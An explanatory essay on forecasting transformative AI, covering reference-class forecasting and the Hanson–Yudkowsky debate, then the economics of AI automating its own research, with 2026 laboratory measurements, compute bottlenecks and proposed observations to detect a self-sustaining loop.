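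### Evidence from schools and railways

The best evidence for the outside view comes from ordinary projects. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints a famous example from 1976, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a course on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each team member to write down how long the rest of the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

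The expert knew the record of other teams when he made his first estimate but had not thought to use it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that this is typical, because people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases.

Transport planners make the same mistake on much more expensive projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that railways cost an average of 44.7 per cent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. New railways carried about half the passengers that planners had expected. Most of the errors ran in the same direction, and cost forecasts did not improve in 70 years, whereas errors caused by bad data would go in both directions and shrink as the data improved. Flyvbjerg therefore blames optimism and deliberate understatement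 by planners who want their projects approved.

Flyvbjerg's remedy is to choose a group of comparable past projects, find out how widely their results varied, and place the new project within that range. If a planner expects a railway to cost £1 billion, and similar lines ran 45 per cent over budget on average, the forecast becomes £1.45 billion.

Britain made this method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average British overrun then fell from 38 to 5 per cent. British projects also beat the government's target for finishing within budget, while American projects, whose planners rarely used the method, fell short of it. British budgets became much better forecasts of what projects would cost. However, a bigger budget reduces the overrun without making a railway cheaper, and critics worry that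 managers will spend spare money because it is there.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented results, and that choosing comparable cases is harder for unfamiliar technologies. He thinks it helps most with projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known technology, such as a city's first tram line. An AI system that could do the work of AI researchers would be a very different case. However, *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) warns of "uniqueness bias", planners' tendency to see their projects as more unusual than they are. AI may be unlike anything before it, but planners have often said the same about projects that turned out to be ordinary.

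### Every case belongs to many classes

Suppose a life insurer wants to know the chance that a 45-year-old customer who smokes and runs marathons will die in the next year. Among people his age, 6 in 1,000 smokers die each year, but only 1 in 1,000 marathon runners do. The insurer has no records of smokers who run marathons, so its statistics support two answers.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) divides it into two questions. The first is what the customer's chance of dying really is. Hájek answers that every probability depends on a condition, so the customer has one chance given that he smokes and another given that he runs. The second is which of these probabilities to act on, and Hájek accepts that this problem remains.

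*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) shows that data can help when there are many predictions to check. Suppose one insurer's model expects 60 deaths among 10,000 customers and another's expects 10. If 35 of them die that year, both models were wrong, and the insurers can correct them. This does not work for a prediction about one person, or about whether AI will transform the economy by 2036, which is also a single case. Forecasters can still get some of the benefit by asking many smaller questions, such as how much AI each industry will use next year, and checking which comparison gives the most accurate answers.

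### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) quotes and answers Eliezer Yudkowsky's mailing-list argument that no past event was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view, meaning a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky thought the method works when a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried almost the same thing. He argued that a forecaster who chooses the comparison cases after framing the question will favour those that support the answer he wants. Hanson replied that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple formulas often beat experts' intuition.

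The dispute grew in June 2008, when Hanson applied his theory of growth modes to AI. His argument had roughly five steps:

1. Forecasts based on past cases usually beat forecasts based on the details of the present case.
2. Growth has sped up enormously on a few occasions, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.
3. Machines able to do most mental work would probably cause another such change.
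4. If it resembled the earlier ones, the economy would then double within weeks.
5. People will say that AI is an exception, and we should be wary of their reasons.

Yudkowsky disputed how widely the evidence for Hanson's opening step applied. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato argues that life follows death as waking follows sleep, and a sceptic asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and does not light again. The sceptic accepts that past cases are a good guide to writing textbooks or Christmas shopping, because similar causes operate each time. But he points out that engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon with no earlier landings to count, because they understood the parts and could calculate how the parts would behave together.

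Yudkowsky also objected to extending a trend after its causes have changed. His example in *The Weak Inside View* was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He expected progress to speed up if minds that ran a million times faster took over from the human engineers who had produced the trend, though he would not say by how much. A reader answered that computers already helped design chips and the doubling time had not shortened, perhaps because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last.

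In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson denied having said that his outside view was the only or best one, or that it overruled inside views. He added that uncertainty weakens inside views too, because a forecaster who knows little must guess which causes matter and how strongly. His later post *Abstraction, Not Analogy* argued that whether two things are similar depends on the purpose of the comparison. For example, we need to know a hammer's length and whether it conducts electricity to decide if it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm, but we need its price and the number sold to estimate its value to the economy. Hanson thought research on economic growth had identified the right features for comparing AI with farming and industry. When Yudkowsky questioned in *Whence Your Abstractions?* whether "sudden growth speedups" were a good basis for a reference class, Hanson said that his ideas came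 from this research and were not an arbitrary list of events.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the evidence, because studies of students and railways cannot show that four transitions spread over half a billion years are a good guide to the next one. But Hanson is right that this weakness in the evidence doesn't make Yudkowsky's own forecast more reliable.

In 2010 Yudkowsky named the problem "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A commenter known as taw had classed expectations of superintelligence with beliefs that a new world is coming, and said that such beliefs had never come true. Hanson's class implied an economy doubling within weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the appearance of human design, and would expect enormous change. Whatever happened, somebody could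 say afterwards that AI had obviously belonged in their class. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that meant accepting vague predictions. He complained most about the warning against claiming that a case is an exception, which he thought discouraged people from considering further arguments. Hanson replied that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had not tried to stop the discussion.

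Both men expected AI to bring far larger changes than electricity did, so taking the outside view does not require a cautious forecast.

### Four classes and four kinds of forecast

| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Large productivity gains came decades after invention | Slow economic change |
| Earlier promises about AI | Most dates passed without success | Announced dates will slip |
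| Measured performance trends | Mostly steady progress, with rare large jumps | Abilities will keep improving at about their recent pace |
| Growth modes | Farming and industry each sped up growth many times over | A far faster economy, at an uncertain date |

These forecasts can all be true. An AI might gain some ability five years later than its laboratory's leader promised, after steady progress on every test. Hospitals might then take another twenty years to reorganise, and economic growth might speed up greatly after that. The classes conflict when a forecaster uses them to answer the same question, such as whether AI will transform the economy within ten years.

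Tom Davidson tried to forecast human-level AI without relying heavily on any one precedent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that he started from Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. After n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is m ÷ (n + m + 1). If each year since the Dartmouth project of 1956 counts as one failure, n is 70, and the chance of success within ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12 per cent.

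Someone using the rule still has to make choices that change the answer. Laplace's law gives the very first attempt a 50 per cent chance, which is far too high for 1956. Lowering that to 1 per cent reduces the ten-year chance to about 6 per cent. But if an attempt means a doubling of the computing power used in research, with 40 doublings so far and 20 expected in the next ten years, Laplace's law gives a chance of 20 ÷ 61, or about 33 per cent. Davidson's central estimates ranged from the middle of the century to the 2030s, depending on such assumptions.

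Combining several reference classes still requires judgment about how to weight them. Suppose that comparing AI with electricity gives a 5 per cent chance of transformation within ten years, and that extending AI's recent progress gives 50 per cent. Weighting these forecasts at 80 and 20 per cent produces a combined forecast of 14 per cent (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50), while weighting them equally produces 27.5 per cent from the same historical evidence. If new research on electrification cut the 5 per cent to 1, the 14 per cent forecast would fall only to 10.8, so in this example the choice of weights matters far more than the details of how factories adopted motors.

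New evidence can change the weights. Suppose the first person thought that most industries had a 10 per cent chance of reporting large productivity gains from AI within five years if electricity was the right guide, and a 40 per cent chance if recent progress was. If most industries then report such gains, the odds between the two comparisons change from 80:20 to (80 × 10):(20 × 40), which is even. If the forecasts based on each comparison stayed at 5 and 50 per cent, the overall forecast would rise from 14 to 27.5 per cent. Forecasters who disagree about the weights could therefore make progress by writing down in advance what each comparison leads them to expect over the next few years.

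### Telling a good class from a convenient one

Past cases should share a cause with the case being forecast. *The Outside View isn't magic* defends Moore's law as a basis for forecasts partly because a regular trend within one kind of technology probably has an explanation, even if nobody has found it yet. It considers Hanson's growth modes a weaker basis. The benefits of electrification depended on reorganising factories, so by this test it is a better guide to AI in hospitals than in software companies, which can leave more of the reorganising to AI.

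Forecasters should also choose cases before they know which conclusion the cases support. Paul David picked the dynamo in 1990 to explain why computers had so far disappointed economists, so he needed a technology whose benefits came late. This makes the dynamo a biased sample of how long technologies take to bring benefits, even if his history is right. AI Impacts has the opposite bias, because it asked the public for technologies that seemed to have jumped ahead. It would be fairer to write a rule for what counts, such as use in more than half of industries, and then include every technology that meets it.

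The comparison class should also have enough cases. AI Impacts looked at 38 trends, but the classes that predict the largest or slowest economic changes are tiny. Hanson compared two economic transitions, and economists have studied steam, electricity and computers closely.

Finally, forecasters should test a class of past cases by leaving one out and predicting it from the others. Steam had its greatest effect on British productivity about 90 years after Watt's patent, and electricity transformed American factories about 40 years after the first power stations. A forecaster who averaged the two when the microprocessor appeared in 1971 would have expected computers to take 65 years, but American productivity growth sped up after about 25. If we count from the first electronic computers in the 1940s instead, the delay was about 50 years, which is much closer to the forecast. The test is only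 fair if the forecaster fixes the starting point in advance. British transport planners passed a stricter version of this test, because they had to budget for projects that nobody had built yet.

### What historians' warnings mean for both sides

Fressoz distrusts lessons from history, and the Royal Society warns against superficial comparisons. Both are reasons to doubt Altman's appeal to the Industrial Revolution, but also to doubt predictions of AI's timing based on the electric motor. Haigh's history of AI as a brand is likewise a reason to doubt forecasts based on expert systems.

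Edgerton took an outside view himself when he told the House of Lords about earlier announcements of a fourth industrial revolution, with past claims of revolution as his reference class. To judge how reliable such claims are, he would have needed to count the ones that proved right, such as those about electricity and the computer, along with the ones that proved wrong.

Forecasters can't avoid choosing a reference class by giving up on comparisons. A government that assumes the next ten years will resemble the last ten has chosen the last ten as its reference class. It can't simply rely on AI specialists either, because their predictions of when human-level AI will arrive have contained little information. A 2013 blog post, *Model Combination and Adjustment*, recommends using several reference classes and saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". This wording would at least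 remind people that somebody chose the cases.

Historians can be most useful by explaining why a past change took as long as it did, because forecasters can then check whether AI faces the same delays.

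## Technology that speeds up its own development

People did nearly all the research that improved the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. AI systems now write much of the code for the next AI systems and run many of the experiments. Forecasters who expect rapid change argue that this removes AI from the reference class of electricity and the computer:

1. Earlier technologies improved only as fast as people could do research on them.
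2. AI systems are taking over the research that improves AI.
3. Better AI systems do this research faster, and so produce still better ones.
4. AI progress can therefore speed itself up, and the delays of earlier technologies are no guide to it.

A critic can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, because the gain may shrink each time round the loop.

### From ultraintelligent machines to coding agents

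In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He also thought people would probably build such a machine before 2000.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute the word "unquestionably". There would be no explosion if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the machines' ability to find them, or if the machines had to wait for something they could not speed up, such as a supply of chips.

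Today's version of the argument needs only AI systems that are good at the tasks of AI research and cheap enough to run in large numbers, not a machine that is better than people at everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from pasting in snippets from a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files, and considers what would happen if AI could build its own successors. In its most extreme scenario, according to The Decoder, only computing power limits the pace. AI need not do all the research to speed it up. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking large gains that could come before full automation.

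The usual name for this process, "recursive self-improvement", causes confusion. In a note on its economics, METR researchers write that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating or for AI that improves itself without people. Cunningham and colleagues instead look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even with a constant number of researchers and chips.

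### When the loop speeds up

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, which rises when engineers reach the same ability with less computing. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has since fallen by a factor of about 700, so on that measure A has risen 700-fold. Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

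yearly improvement in A = c × L^λ × A^φ

L is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort increases progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects the amount of progress the same researchers can make. It is positive if better software helps them find the next improvement, and negative if the remaining improvements are harder to find.

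While people do the research, L grows mainly when laboratories hire. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The yearly improvement in A is then proportional to A^(φ+λ), and the growth rate rises only if φ + λ is more than 1.

For example, if φ + λ is 1.2, doubling A speeds up progress by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling is twice as big a step, so it takes 2 ÷ 2.3 times as long, or 13 per cent less time. If φ + λ is 0.7, progress speeds up by a factor of only about 1.6, and the next doubling takes 23 per cent longer. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes eight months, which is close to the recent pace.

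| φ + λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 52 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.3 months |

If φ + λ is 0.7, progress fades even though AI does all the research. If it is 1.2, software efficiency doubles infinitely many times in a little over five years. World output in Roodman's model also doubles infinitely many times in a finite period. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so φ + λ would have to fall at some point, and the important question is how much the software would have improved by then.

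Economists can test the condition without measuring φ and λ separately. As long as φ is below 1, φ + λ is above 1 exactly when λ ÷ (1 − φ) is above 1. This ratio is called the return to research, and it roughly equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each been tripling every year, which gives a return of about 1. On that estimate, progress from fully automated AI research would be on the border between fading and accelerating.

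AI does not yet do all the research, so they also estimated how much a better model adds to it. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of the software raises the index by about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, growth accelerates only if those points more than double research effort, which requires a gain of at least 15 per cent per point. Engineers' reports of their own productivity since coding agents appeared suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only half, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself, although the gain seems to be rising.

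This conclusion could easily be wrong. Published estimates of software progress run from threefold to tenfold a year, depending partly on how much of the process they include. If the true figure is tenfold and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9 per cent figure is also weak, since people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR thought Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and wording.

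### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26 per cent of this work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

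Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The company therefore relied on its own models to assess their own contribution. The measure could also jump even if Claude's contribution to every task grew gradually, because many tasks could pass the threshold for "led" in the same half-year.

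OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives a success rate instead. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so this is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents did. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents get better. Results varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

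According to an earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work by mid-August. However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

AI seems to be getting better at research judgment. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude suggested the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its suggestion matched or beat the human researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

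Estimates of the overall effect are less certain. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then examined the company with unusually good access and estimated that progress there had about doubled in speed, according to Globaia, an educational website. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if progress did double in speed, the acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the speed-up kept growing without more people or chips.

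AI progress also sped up before AI could do much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI also reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the unusually large improvement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as crediting human research rather than help from AI. Faster progress therefore does not by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

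Growth in computing power is another possible cause. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the threefold yearly gain they assume for software efficiency. They add that better algorithms have historically depended on this growth, so software might improve more slowly if a laboratory had to keep using the same chips.

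### Feedback before AI

Technologies have long helped to improve themselves. From the early eighteenth century, steam engines pumped water out of mines that supplied coal for more engines. By Crafts's figures, three rounds of improvement each cut the coal needed for a given amount of work by a factor of about 2.5. These rounds took roughly 55, 80 and 55 years, so progress did not steadily accelerate despite the feedback.

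Chips are a closer comparison, because engineers use computers to design the next generation of them. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a fairly steady rate, but only because companies hired many more researchers. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

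All of this is compatible with forecasts of acceleration. Steam engines made coal cheaper but did no engineering, so they could not add to L. Earlier technologies are good evidence about φ, but none of them replaced its own researchers, so they cannot show whether φ + λ is above 1 for AI. Chip design is the nearest case, since software took over work such as circuit layout that engineers once did by hand. It shows that a technology can automate a large part of its own development without accelerating, as long as people still have to do the rest.

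### Chips and experiments

AI researchers usually have to try a new training method to find out whether it works, and this takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing to test, a laboratory with ten times as many researchers and the same chips would test no more ideas than before.

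Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far AI laboratories can replace chips with researchers' work, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers and chips could largely replace each other. In the other, which assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, a laboratory needed more of both. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and data on four companies over ten years are probably too limited to settle the question.

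In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its newest class of model for security reasons, and over the following week the chips assigned to training experiments on that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly moved experiments on other models onto about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, which suggests that they were short of chips rather than ideas.

Forecasters who expect acceleration answer that better software reduces the need for chips. If engineers halve the computing that an experiment uses, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and researchers with better judgment waste fewer experiments. A laboratory can also spend the revenue from better models on more chips, but it would then depend on chip factories and power companies, which cannot expand as fast as software improves. A shortage of chips may therefore slow the loop without stopping it, but nobody has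 good evidence of how much it would slow it.

### The slowest step

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of staff time, and AI takes over 26 of them. People still have to do the other 74, so the same staff can finish at most 100 ÷ 74, or 1.35, times as many projects, even if the AI does its part instantly. The limit rises to 2 times if AI takes over half the hours, 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. For the same reason, a factory gains little from a faster machine if the goods then wait for a slow one.

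Anthropic's total speed-up could be larger than the 26 per cent alone would allow, because Claude also helps with the rest of the work. If people did the remaining 74 of every 100 hours of work 1.5 times as fast, they would need about 49 hours, and research would go about twice as fast. The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks, and Claude's share of the work grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

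The last tasks may be much harder to automate than the early ones. OpenAI expects the hardest of them to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. A laboratory using such an agent would see a rush of improvements and then a slowdown. The software can impose a similar limit. If a training run splits its computing equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, the run can never become more than twice as efficient.

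A measured rise in output can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A reader discussing a post by METR's Thomas Kwa considered an engineer who used to spend half her time on code. If every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, even instant coding could only double her output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that was not worth writing before, for example to test ideas that usually fail. That code has some value, but the eightfold rise overstates the increase in research.

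### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread like earlier technologies, and they say their argument holds even if AI learns to improve itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that governments should pay less attention to how quickly AI's abilities improve and more to how people use them.

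In their economic model, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Algorithms are easy to test automatically, so AI could get better at improving them at an accelerating rate while progressing much more slowly at most other jobs. Economic growth might then not accelerate at all. But slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back AI's improvement of its own algorithms, which depends on chips and electricity rather than customers.

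Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to predict what comes after the advanced but still controllable AI they expect. They compare our position to that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but not about computers. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject a "fast takeoff". This is reasonable if the later stage is decades away. But that stage could arrive within a few years if AI greatly speeds up its own development, so their decision not to look further ahead depends on whether they are right to reject a fast takeoff.

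### Observations that would separate the two views

Rapid progress is compatible with both views. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this precise with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. AI could progress quickly even with a number below 1, because laboratories keep adding people and chips. The number could also pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration.

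More specific observations would help:

| Observation | If the loop is weak | If the loop sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory stops adding staff and chips for a year | Software progress slows | Software progress keeps its pace or speeds up |
| Some research teams, chosen at random, get a better model | Research speeds up by about 10% or less per index point | Research speeds up by about 15% or more per index point |
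| People still lead some of the research | The same tasks remain and fill more of their time | Their share keeps shrinking, including in planning and choosing ideas |

The thresholds in the middle row depend on rough estimates by Cunningham and colleagues, so they would need updating. A randomised trial would still be much better evidence than asking engineers how productive they feel.

A government that waited to see successive doublings get shorter would wait a long time. If φ + λ were 1.2 and the first doubling took eight months, the second would take seven, a difference that current measurements could easily miss. The doubling time would halve only after five doublings, or about two and a half years. The next five would take about fifteen months, so the government would have much less time to respond to them.

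The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, also warns in *When AI Builds AI* that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It notes that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies report how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and how researchers spend their time. If spending shifted quickly from salaries to computing while researchers spent less and less time on the research itself, outsiders would have reason to think that people no longer determined how fast the research advanced.
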